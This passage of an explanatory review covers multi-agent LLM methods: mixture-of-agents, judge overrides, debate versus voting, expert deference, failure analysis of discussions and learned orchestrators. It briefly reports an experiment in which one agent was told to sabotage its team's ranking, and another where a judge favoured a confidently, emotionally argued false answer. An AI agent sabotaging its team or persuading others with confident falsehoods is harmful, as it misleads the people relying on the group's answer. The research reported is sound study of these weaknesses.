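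*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) made this approach well known. Several models write drafts, another model combines them, and the process can repeat in layers. Using only open models, the method scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, ahead of GPT-4o. In that benchmark, a judge based on GPT-4 compares each answer with one by GPT-4.

In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether the mixture itself was responsible. Answers merged from one draft by each of six open models scored 59.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while answers merged from six drafts by the best of those models, WizardLM-2-8x22B, scored 65.7%. WizardLM scored 53.1% alone and the other five scored between 25.4% and 43.9%, so using all six models meant replacing five of WizardLM's drafts with weaker ones.

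They then tried 13 mixtures of three small models: a general one, a maths specialist and a coding specialist. The general model, Qwen2-7B, merged the drafts each time.

| | MMLU (knowledge) | CRUX (code) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model alone | 66.16% | 49.51% | 69.57% |
| Best of 13 mixtures | 68.90% | 47.00% | 67.62% |
| Six drafts by that test's best model | 69.01% | 50.75% | 68.42% |

On code and maths, even the best mixture did worse than the specialist alone. Having Qwen2-7B merge six of the maths specialist's drafts also lowered the maths score, probably because Qwen2-7B is weaker at maths than the specialist.

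The paper's headline average gain of 3.8% depends on knowing which test each question comes from. It compares the best mixture across all three tests (60.04%) with a system that uses the best model for each test, both to write the drafts and to merge them (63.81%). When the coding specialist was used for everything, its six drafts scored 59.69%, slightly below the best mixture. The study is strong evidence against adding weak models, but weaker evidence against mixing models of similar quality.

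Josef Chen tested that case with six models that were each 74% to 86.5% accurate. Combining answers from different models beat combining repeated answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points across 60 ways of splitting the data. On MATH-500, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) also reports that a mixture of models beat the best single model on formal logic with the same number of agents.

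Maryanskyy and colleagues argue that the dispute is really about how the coordinator uses the drafts. If it chooses one, the result should depend on the team's average accuracy *M*, the oracle's accuracy *O* and the judge's skill *s*, which is 0 for a random choice and 1 for a perfect one:

accuracy = *sO* + (1 − *s*)*M*

A mixed team therefore beats the best model only if *s* exceeds (best − *M*)/(*O* − *M*). In the ten-question example at the start, the agents scored 80%, 70% and 60%, and the oracle 90%. The threshold is (80 − 70)/(90 − 70) = 0.5, so a judge would have to recover more than half the distance from a random choice to the oracle to beat agent A.

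The experiment used 42 open-ended tasks, such as reviewing code and writing policy advice. The table shows how often judges preferred each system's output to a single answer from Claude Opus, with a tie counting as half a win. The middle column shows the preferences of the three judges that also chose the winning drafts, and the last column shows those of two models that had no part in the choice.

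| Team and method | Same judges | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku; judges choose | 92.9% | 72.6% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro; judges choose | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Three copies of Opus; judges choose | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro; vote | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro; merge | 17.9% | 31.2% |

Judges naturally approve of drafts they have already chosen, so the last column is the fairer test. In that column, choosing still beats merging by about 30 points. However, Claude Sonnet wrote the merged answers, and they competed with an answer by Claude Opus, a larger model from the same company. Some of the loss may therefore reflect Sonnet's writing rather than merging itself. The tasks also have no answer key, so the results measure judges' preferences rather than their ability to find a right answer.

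The best team in the table included Haiku, the weakest model. The researchers suggest that a weak draft makes the best one easier to spot, but they hadn't planned this comparison. Including Haiku would also be risky with a weaker judge, which might choose Haiku's draft.

### Overruling the judge

If a judge sometimes rejects a well-supported right answer, a coordinator can limit when the judge's choice is final. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) reports a small test on 30 questions that require linking facts from several documents. The judge got 3 right when it chose freely among four answers, while a vote got 6. The system got 8 right when the judge could overturn the usual choice only if the change satisfied a fixed rule. The difference between 6 and 8 could easily be luck.

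DarkForest, the system by Li and colleagues that weighs agreements by their past record, works the other way round. A language model decides first, and a fixed rule can overturn its choice. Three agents answer separately, and a program scores each group of matching answers:

score = *R* × the sum of *αρδ*(0.5 + *c*) over the agents in the group

Here *α* is an agent's past accuracy and *c* is its stated confidence. *ρ* reduces the weight of badly formatted answers, and *δ* reduces the weight of agents that tend to agree. *R* is how often this combination of agents has been right when they agreed. Dividing each score by the total gives each answer's share of the evidence. The language model reads the question and a summary of these figures, then proposes a final answer.

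The rule replaces that proposal with the best-supported answer if the two differ and three conditions hold:

- At least a minimum number of agents gave the best-supported answer.
- Its share of the evidence reaches a threshold, by default about two thirds.
- Its lead over the second answer reaches another threshold, 25 points on the maths test and 20 on the legal one.

Suppose two agents with past accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 give the same answer, each with a confidence of 0.8, and they have been right 85% of the time when they agreed. If neither discount applies, their group scores 0.85 × (0.8 × 1.3 + 0.7 × 1.3) = 1.66. A third agent, with a past accuracy of 0.6, gives a different answer with a confidence of 0.9. If it has been right 60% of the time when no other agent agreed with it, its group scores 0.6 × 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.50. The pair has 77% of the evidence and a lead of 53 percentage points,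 so if the minimum is two agents, the pair's answer is kept regardless of the language model's output.

Li and colleagues tested the rule with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Mathstral-7B, on 500 questions from each of two tests:

| | MATH | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Language model decides, no override | 75.4% | 65.6% |
| Language model decides, with override | 76.8% | 68.0% |
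| Best-supported answer, no language model | 76.8% | 67.2% |

The override got 7 more questions right on MATH and 12 more on LegalBench, without any extra model calls. It changed the answer on 13.8% of the MATH questions, and in about a quarter of those cases the new answer was wrong. Raising the evidence threshold to 80% made wrong overrides rarer, but it also removed useful ones, and accuracy fell on both tests.

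The last row of the table weakens the case for having a language model decide. Reporting the best-supported answer did equally well on MATH, using less than half as many tokens, and got only four fewer questions right on LegalBench. The override was therefore mostly undoing mistakes the language model introduced. A stronger model might be worth using, since these models were small even by early 2026 standards.

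The kind of answer DarkForest protects also differs from the kind Ji and colleagues wanted to rescue. In the debt question, the pair in the example above could be the two agents that overlooked the footnote. If the language model noticed it and proposed "yes", the override would change the answer back to "no".

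## What happens when agents discuss before the choice?

A coordinator can let the agents read one another's answers and revise their own before it chooses. This is called multi-agent debate, although the agents usually don't have to take opposing sides. Each agent first answers alone. In every later round, it receives the question again with the other agents' latest answers and reasoning, and gives an updated answer. The debate ends after a set number of rounds or when the agents all agree. The coordinator then takes a vote or lets a moderator, usually another language model, decide.

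Discussion is meant to let agents catch one another's mistakes. On the debt question, the two agents that answered "no" could read the third agent's reasoning, check the footnote it mentions and switch to "yes". The vote, which would have gone to "no" before the debate, would then give the right answer. But the third agent could also see that the other two calculations agree and switch to "no".

*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) compared debates with a single agent's answers on six tests and counted how often debate corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. On the medical test MedQA, debate corrected 11.9% of the answers and spoiled 6.6%. On GSM8K, it corrected 19.1% and spoiled 14.0%. Debate raised accuracy by 1.5 to 5.3 percentage points across the six tests but used about four to six times as many tokens. The single agent had only one attempt, so the comparison didn't control for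 token use. The gains could also come from having several agents rather than from their discussion.

### Debate or vote?

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of discussion from that of voting by comparing a vote taken before any discussion with one taken after it. Five copies of one model answered questions from seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table shows average accuracy.

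| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds, all agents read all others | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds, all agents read all others | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds through a central agent | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting alone raised scores more than any form of debate, and longer debates did worse. For Qwen, the difference comes entirely from arithmetic, where a vote scored 99% and a two-round debate scored 76%. On the other six tests, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. Llama's debates scored about 2.5 points below the vote even without arithmetic. The larger Qwen2.5-32B did no better with debate than with a vote on the two tests the researchers tried.

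Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose there are five agents, each with an urn of ten balls, six of them for the right answer. Each agent draws a ball to decide its answer, reads all five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each. On average three of the five answers are right, so the urn then holds nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60%. Five right answers would raise the share to 73% and only one would lower it to 47%, but these changes cancel out on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed almost flat from round to round, as the model predicts.

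The model also suggests why a vote can be less accurate after a debate. All five agents add the same balls, so their answers become more alike, and voting helps less when agents make the same mistakes.

However, the proof assumes that agents only count answers, so it leaves out the main benefit debate is supposed to have, that agents can recognise a good argument. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this proof with a 2025 proof by Hu and others that debate can beat a majority vote if at least one agent starts with a response that strongly fits the truth. Which proof applies depends on whether the other agents can tell that this response is better than theirs.

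Choi and colleagues also tried to steer debates towards right answers. When agents kept any right answer they had given, five-round debates with Qwen2.5-7B averaged 82.9%, but this rule requires the answer key. In one practical version, agents kept an answer that matched the previous round's majority, and in another, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, reaching about 76% at best, but neither beat the vote without debate.

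### One expert among four

Copies of one model have little new information to exchange. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) instead tested teams whose members differed widely in ability. The four agents in each team answered alone, announced their answers in random order and held four rounds of open discussion. Each then gave a final answer, and the majority answer became the team's answer. No agent had an assigned role.

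The researchers used 100 questions from each of five benchmarks and formed a team of four different models for each benchmark. Working alone on HLE, GPT-5 was right 29% of the time, while Claude Opus 4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were right 12.5% to 15% of the time. The expert on a question was a model that had answered it correctly or, if none had, the model with the highest accuracy on the whole benchmark. In one version of the experiment, they told the team which model was the expert.

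| Test | Vote, no discussion | Best fixed model | Team | Team, expert named | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44.0% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| HLE | 14.0% | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member. On these benchmarks, "best member" means whichever model was right on each question, so the comparison is with the oracle. The percentages are relative to the oracle's score. On HLE, the team scored 28.0% and the oracle 47.5%, a gap of 19.5 points, which is 41.1% of the oracle's score.

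The unaided teams scored 0.5 to 2 points below the best fixed model on four tests, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 100 questions. On MATH-500 they scored 10.5 points below it.

Discussion also beat the vote on all five tests, most clearly on HLE, where it doubled the vote's score. GPT-5 was about twice as accurate there as any of its teammates, but they could outvote it. Discussion can evidently lead weaker agents to adopt a stronger one's answer, an effect that tests with copies of one model can't show. But the team made at least 24 model calls per question to do about as well as GPT-5 did with one.

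A team can fall short of the oracle because it fails to identify its expert, or because it identifies the expert but doesn't defer to it. Pappu and colleagues measure the first failure by how much the team improves when they name the expert, and the second by how far it still falls short. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the unaided teams scored 60.8%, the teams with a named expert 68.0% and the oracle 73.9%. Naming the expert therefore closed 7.2 points of the 13.1-point gap. Teams with a named expert also beat the best fixed model on four tests, by 1.5 to 8 points. An operator couldn't name the expert, though, because finding the expert for each question required the answer key.

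By this measure, identifying the expert was a slightly larger problem than deferring to it. Pappu and colleagues still conclude that deferring is the main problem, based on three tasks that psychologists use to study human teams. In NASA Moon Survival, the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. The error is the total number of places that the items are from their positions in NASA's ranking. Lost at Sea works the same way, but the scenario is a yacht fire and the reference ranking comes from the US Coast Guard. In Student Body President, the team ranks four candidates, and the information they all share points to the wrong one.

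The researchers gave all the expert information to one agent. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and lower errors are better.

| Task | Expert alone | Team | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert made almost no difference on the two survival tasks, even though the instructions told every agent to start from the expert's complete ranking and avoid averaging. Earlier research found that human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. Four agents that all had the expert information did about as well as one, so the discussion wasn't the problem. An automatic search for better instructions cut the error on the Moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, mostly by telling the agents to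 copy the expert, but the expert alone had an error of 13.6.

The transcripts show how teams lost the expert's knowledge. In one Moon discussion, the expert refused to move the portable heater up the list, because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument and proposed eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon and student tasks, teams whose members compromised more fell further behind their expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and teams whose members deferred more stayed closer. The pattern on Lost at Sea was similar but not statistically significant.

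Ranking items makes this kind of compromise easy. If the expert puts an item tenth and the others put it fourth, the team can settle on seventh. A multiple-choice question has no middle position, which may be why naming the expert helped more on the benchmarks.

Larger teams fell further behind their expert. Across teams of two, four and eight agents, the correlation between team size and the shortfall ranged from 0.32 to 0.59. Each team had only one expert, so the share of uninformed agents rose from a half to seven eighths. The result therefore shows the effect of adding agents that know less, rather than of size alone.

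The same tendency to compromise limits the damage a bad agent can do. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking on each survival task and told it to sabotage the team. The team's ranking got only slightly worse. But the researchers ran each version only three times, and the worst possible ranking should be easy to reject, so a saboteur that argued for one plausible mistake might do more harm.

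### How a wrong answer spreads

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that a mixed team can be less accurate after a discussion than in a vote without one. They tested ten teams of three agents, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The table shows the accuracy of five of these teams in a vote before the discussion and in another after two rounds of it.

| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
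|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| One of each model | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |

Accuracy fell with discussion in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and test. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, but the team of two Llamas and one Mistral lost 6.8 to 8.2 points on every test, about twice as much as the team of three Llamas. Mistral was by far the weakest model and, on its own, was right only 34% to 42% of the time.

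Agents changed from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it, which is when the vote most depends on their persuading the others. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this didn't reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

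A confident opponent is more persuasive. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models, one of them Qwen3, debated questions about cause and effect, and they changed their answers more often when the other model stated higher confidence. Models that defended their answers didn't become less confident after criticism, and those that switched often became more confident in the new answer than they had been in the old one. This can help models reach the right answer. In 577 cases, the debate corrected a first model that had been wrong with a confidence above 90%. But a model that responds to confidence will also give way to an agent that is confidently wrong. Wynn and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which the judge often chose one agent's false answer, argued with confidence and emotion, over another agent's calmly stated true answer.

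*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes training agents to handle confidence better. Each agent attaches a score from 0 to 10 to its answer, and the training rewards scores that match how often the agent is right. A second stage teaches the agents to use one another's scores, since even a well-calibrated score doesn't help if the other agents ignore it.

A model may change its answer simply because someone asks again, not because another agent persuaded it, as *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) points out. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) therefore also had agents reconsider their answers alone. Of the 5,200 cases it classified from MMLU-Pro, 1,923 were changes that came from reconsideration. In 960 others, the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but adopted another agent's answer after seeing it without any reasoning. The agents' confidence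 was of little use in predicting either kind of change. Across all 24,500 first answers, it averaged 99.5 out of 100 when they were right and 97.2 when they were wrong.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a single round of debate removed nearly all disagreement, and that by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Most of this effect came from having the agents reconsider and showing them the others' answers, and full arguments added only a little. Replacing one agent's vote with a verifier's corrected some decisions before the debate but none afterwards, because one vote can't overturn a unanimous group. An operator that wants to check a close vote should therefore do so before the agents read one another's answers.

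When agents discuss before choosing, the majority usually wins. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three agents that began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases across the three models tested. If the agents had copied one another at random until they agreed, the majority's answer would have won 67% of the time, so the majority had only modestly more influence than its numbers alone would give it. Extending the debate to twelve rounds led to few further changes. The medical committee that Ji and colleagues tested also tended to keep the most common first answer.

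### Influence and competence

In May 2026, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, set out when a discussion should beat its best member. They borrowed a model that sociologists use for the spread of opinions. An agent's belief is a set of probabilities over the possible answers, and after each round it becomes

*γ* × first belief + (1 − *γ*) × [*α* × current belief + (1 − *α*) × average of the others' beliefs]

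Here *γ* measures how strongly the agent holds to its first belief, and *α* how much weight it gives its current one. The average gives more weight to agents that influence this agent more. If the agents keep talking, and at least some first beliefs still carry weight, the group settles on a weighted average of the agents' first beliefs, where each agent's weight is its influence.

Suppose the agent that noticed the footnote gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and the two that overlooked it give "yes" 0.2 each. With equal influence, the group's probability of "yes" ends at 0.43, so the group answers "no". If the first agent has 60% of the influence, the probability ends at 0.62 and the group answers "yes". The first agent needs more than about 43% of the influence for the group to answer "yes".

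Bause and colleagues prove that a discussion beats the best single agent, as measured by the Brier score, when

specialisation gain + diversity > routing regret

The specialisation gain is how much better the score would be if the group always followed the agent with the lowest expected error on the current question, instead of the best agent overall. Diversity is how much the score improves from averaging beliefs that differ. Routing regret is how much it worsens from giving influence to less competent agents. For example, suppose the best agent overall has a Brier score of 0.20, where lower is better, and following the best agent for each question would give 0.12. The specialisation gain is then 0.08. If diversity is 0.03 and routing regret is 0.10, the group scores 0.12 + 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.19, slightly better than its best member. If routing regret is 0.12, the group scores 0.21, slightly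 worse than its best member.

To find out which agents become influential, the researchers had groups of five agents discuss questions for five rounds. Each group ran on GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen2.5-14B or Qwen2.5-72B, and the agents often received different roles, such as doctor or careless student. The best predictor of an agent's influence was its confidence relative to the others', measured from the spread of its first belief. Agents that stuck to their first belief also had more influence. A program using these and related measures predicted with 90% accuracy whether an agent would become the most influential, but always predicting "no" would be 80% accurate in a group of five.

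More competent agents tended to gain influence, and the groups often beat a plain average of their members' first beliefs. But this depends on how well confidence indicates competence on the question. In the Argonne records of gpt-oss-120b on maths, confidence was a weak sign of competence, and following the most confident agent barely beat choosing at random.

### Inside 3,211 failed discussions

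In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 3,211 discussions that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. Teams of open models, from Llama 3.2 3B to gpt-oss-120b, answered questions in medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other subjects. Most teams had three, five or seven models. Most discussions had a limit of five rounds. Language models labelled the errors in the transcripts, and the labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 200.

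For comparison, the researchers labelled 500 successful discussions. Of these, 91.2% also contained at least one error.

| Error | Successful discussions | Failed discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning or misunderstanding | 35% | 35% |
| Misused tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction | 8% | 60% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that failed discussions differ from successful ones more in whether agents recover from mistakes than in whether they make them. That is partly true by definition, since agents who end with the right answer must have recovered from any mistake that mattered. The labelling also exaggerates the contrast. The labelling model was told when a discussion had failed and looked for causes, but it wasn't told the outcome of successful discussions. Faulty reasoning was equally common in both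 groups, which is still informative because this difference in labelling should have made the rates unequal.

Errors peaked in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. In the first round, agents made more individual mistakes, such as misreading the question. In the second, they began to agree on wrong answers. In later rounds they increasingly failed to correct these answers, and once they had settled on a wrong interpretation, they usually kept it.

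Yet the discussions improved accuracy overall. On the six tests that didn't involve coding, the first-round majority was right in 38.7% of discussions and the final answer in 55.8%. Discussion corrected a wrong majority in 20.7% of cases and replaced a right one with a wrong answer in 3.6%. Some of this gain probably came from agents filling in missing answers rather than persuading each other. On MedQA, the share of right answers rose from 7% to 63%, but in about half of those discussions at least one agent gave no definite answer at some point. On ethics questions, however, discussion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 61.5%.

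A right answer held by a minority was more likely to get lost in a larger team:

| Agents | Right minority prevailed | Right minority lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9% of discussions | 11.4% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 14.7% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 17.7% |

A larger team is more likely to include at least one agent with the right answer, so there are more cases in which a correct minority could lose. That can't explain why fewer correct minorities prevailed.

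Moderators didn't reliably prevent these losses. The researchers found a failure of the moderator or hierarchy in 42.9% of failed discussions. That category is broad, and in most of its cases the team drifted or kept changing direction. In 348 discussions, the moderator or supervisor failed to ask the right questions or enforce a check. In 219, about 7% of all failures, the last step selected or assembled the wrong answer from what the agents had provided.

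Discussion also made confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Agents' average confidence rose by 5.5 points in discussions that ended with a right answer and by 10.5 points in those that ended with a wrong one. It finished at 93.1 and 89.3 respectively, so the gap shrank from about 9 points to 4. A coordinator that uses confidence should therefore record it before the agents talk.

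### What helped, and what didn't

Pitre and colleagues used the same questions to compare set-ups that differed in only one respect. Giving agents retrieved documents had the largest effect of any change they tested, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two tests that require linking several facts. The documents mostly helped by supplying facts that the agents lacked, so a single agent would probably benefit too. But they also reduced premature agreement and wrong interpretations, perhaps because agents could check claims against them.

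Increasing the team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became less common, but the larger teams lost more correct minority answers and recovered less often after an agent failed to answer. Explicit roles, such as sceptic or verifier, had no detectable effect. Adding a supervisor reduced how often teams switched back and forth between answers, but didn't reduce failures.

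A coordinator can also save tokens by skipping the discussion when the agents' first answers are unanimous, and it gives up few chances to correct a mistake by doing so. When the agents in this study agreed in the first round, they were right 82.1% of the time. Discussions that continued ended with a right answer only 46.4% of the time, mostly because the questions were harder.

A single agent has no other agents to agree with, so Fan and colleagues have it answer, argue for an alternative and state its confidence in both. A small classifier then checks the response for signs of hesitation, such as hedging words, and starts a debate only if one seems likely to help. This used up to 92% fewer tokens than the methods they compared it with and improved accuracy by up to 13.5%. On MedQA, debating every question gave an accuracy of 81.9%. A perfect classifier would have reached 88.5% by keeping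 every correction and avoiding every debate that turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Pitre and colleagues built a similar warning system for ongoing discussions. It tracks changes in agents' answers and confidence, without reading their messages, and predicts whether a particular failure will begin in the next round. The AUROC was 0.75 for premature agreement and 0.78 for disagreement that the team never properly resolves. They suggest checking the evidence when the system warns of premature agreement and comparing the conflicting answers when it warns of unresolved disagreement, but they haven't tested whether either response works.

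## How does an orchestrator assign the steps of a task?

An orchestrator gives agents different parts of a task, one step at a time, whereas in a discussion every agent works on the same question. At each step, the orchestrator reads the work so far and picks an agent, often with a role such as planning or checking. It then sends the agent instructions and some of the earlier results. When the agent replies, the orchestrator accepts the result, has the step redone, or stops and reports an answer.

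The orchestrator also has to decide how much each agent sees. A short context costs less and stops an agent from simply going along with the previous one. But an agent can't correct a mistake if it never sees the evidence.

### How an early mistake reaches the answer

Suppose the annual report in the debt question gives revenue of $1,000 million for the earlier year and $1,100 million for last year. The main table shows debt of $440 million and then $460 million, but a footnote restates the $440 million as $400 million. An orchestrator splits the work into four steps:

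| Step | Task | Result | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the debt figures | $440 million, then $460 million | No, the agent overlooked the footnote |
| 2 | Find the revenue figures | $1,000 million, then $1,100 million | Yes |
| 3 | Calculate both growth rates | Debt 4.5%, revenue 10% | Correct arithmetic, wrong debt figure |
| 4 | Check the work and answer | "No, revenue grew faster" | No, debt grew 15% |

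Only the first agent misread anything. The fourth agent checked the arithmetic and found no errors, because the orchestrator had sent it the earlier results but not the pages of the report.

A system with four steps, each right 95% of the time, gives the right answer 81% of the time if the steps' errors are independent and any wrong step spoils the answer. Adding a check after every step that catches 80% of mistakes and never rejects a right result raises this to 95%, if each rejected step is repeated once and the repeat is also right 95% of the time. But the check needs the right evidence, and a checker that never receives the footnote will miss this mistake every time. Some system designs also amplify early errors much more than others.

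A task can fail even when agents carry out every step correctly, if the plan could never have worked. For example, an orchestrator might have an agent search news sites for the company's debt. The searches would return real articles, but none would mention the restated figure. In *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) blame such failures on planners that are too confident that their plans can succeed.

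Their remedy uses a planner with a record of the steps that failed, a diagnoser with a record of those that succeeded, and an executor with a record of all of them. Each agent scores several possible plans and predicts how the others would score them, and the system favours plans whose scores stay stable. This method raised the success rate by an average of 9.75% on six benchmarks. But stable scores don't prove that a plan is feasible. If all three agents wrongly predict that news sites will have the figure, they will agree on a bad plan.

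### Trinity: a model and a role at each turn

In *Trinity*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built an orchestrator that doesn't need to write any instructions. At each turn, Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, reads the question and all the work so far. The researchers discard whatever text it produces and use its internal state, a list of 1,024 numbers. A small added layer turns these into ten scores, one for each of seven models and one for each of three roles:

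- A thinker plans, breaks the problem down or criticises the work so far.
- A worker carries out a step, such as a calculation or a piece of code.
- A verifier accepts the solution or asks for a revision.

The chosen model receives the question, the full record of earlier turns and a standard prompt for its role. Work ends when a verifier accepts the solution or after five turns. The added layer has about 10,000 parameters, and small adjustments inside the language model bring the trained total to just under 20,000. The pool held GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and four open models. Qwen3-32B counts as two of those four because it was used both with and without reasoning.

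Xu and colleagues trained the orchestrator using only whether the final answer was right. Their evolutionary method makes about 32 slightly different copies of the orchestrator, runs each copy 16 times and blends the best ones into the next version. One round therefore takes about 512 complete runs, each with several model calls. A standard form of reinforcement learning instead estimates how each parameter affected the reward, but a single right-or-wrong result gives little information about any one of thousands of parameters. This approach reached 25.3% on the coding test LiveCodeBench, compared with 61.5% for the evolutionary method.

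The researchers then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Each model could write at most 4,096 tokens per call.

| Version | LiveCodeBench | MATH500 | MMLU | RLPR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Trinity | 61.46% | 88.00% | 91.56% | 40.72% | 70.44% |
| No thinker role | 57.80% | 86.20% | 92.75% | 38.00% | 68.69% |
| No roles | 58.28% | 82.00% | 91.64% | 36.15% | 67.02% |
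| Roles, but only GPT-5 | 59.54% | 75.66% | 90.74% | 37.87% | 65.95% |
| Roles, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.51% | 83.05% | 79.41% | 43.00% | 62.99% |
| Roles, but only Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.09% | 82.25% | 88.23% | 34.90% | 61.12% |

Roles added 3.4 points on average, and choosing among models added 4.5 points over using GPT-5 for every role. But much of the second gain may come from recognising the type of task. Using Gemini for MATH500 and RLPR (a general reasoning test) and GPT-5 for the other two would average 69.1%, 1.4 points below full Trinity. This pairing was chosen with the results already known, so the true difference is probably somewhat larger. But Xu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use Qwen's internal state to identify perfectly which of the four tests a question came from. Trinity could therefore have learned something close to the lookup tables that did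 so well against trained routers.

On tests it hadn't trained on, Trinity's lead was small. It scored 50.0% on the maths competition AIME, where the best single models scored 46.7%, a difference of one question in 30. It led by 1.6 points on GPQA-Diamond and tied with Claude Sonnet 4 on the coding test BigCodeBench.

Without the token limit, Trinity scored 86.2% on LiveCodeBench and GPT-5 scored 83.8%, a difference of about four questions out of 175. Trinity's score depended on how many turns it was allowed. It scored 82.3% with at most two turns, which is lower than GPT-5 alone, and 86.3% with six.

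### Conductor: a written plan

Trinity can choose which model works next, but it can't instruct that model to work on a particular part of the problem. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to write such instructions. The trained model writes a complete plan of up to five steps before any agent starts. Each step has an instruction, the ID number of the agent that will carry it out, and an access list that specifies which earlier results that agent receives.

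Access lists allow independent checks. For the debt question, a plan could have two agents look for the figures without access to each other's results, then give both results to a third. If only one of them found the footnote, the third agent would receive two different figures, $440 million and $400 million, which would be a reason to check them.

Conductor used the same pool as Trinity. During training, a plan scored 0 if a program couldn't read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer was right. Conductor wrote several plans for each problem, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average. When all the plans for a problem got the same score, Conductor learned nothing from them. Training took 200 rounds on 960 problems.

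This reward, like Trinity's, depends on the final answer and not on whether the steps were sound. On a yes-or-no question, two mistakes can cancel out, and the plan still receives the full reward.

Conductor averaged 77.3% on seven tests, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best single model overall. Using the best single model for each test would have averaged 75.8%, about 1.4 points below Conductor. This small lead is uncertain because some of the single models' scores came from public leaderboards.

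Conductor's lead was much larger when the researchers restricted the models' output. On AIME, Conductor scored 66.7% under this restriction and the best single models scored 46.7%. With maximum reasoning and output, the scores were 93.3% and 90.8%, so the lead shrank from 20 points to 2.5. A three-step plan gives the agents more room to work than a single short answer, which probably explains part of the 20 points. This can't explain all of the advantage, because Conductor also beat single models that could revise their answers up to five times on the four tests where the researchers compared them.

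Nielsen and colleagues also trained a smaller version, with 3 billion parameters. It learned to pick the same models in nearly the same proportions as the larger version but scored lower on LiveCodeBench. They attribute the difference to the larger version's better instructions. This result is good evidence that an orchestrator's value can come from how it describes the work as well as from which models it chooses, although the larger version may also have ordered the steps better.

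Conductor learned to match the length of its plans to the task. It typically used one or two steps for MMLU's multiple-choice questions and three or four for LiveCodeBench, where it often added planning and verification.

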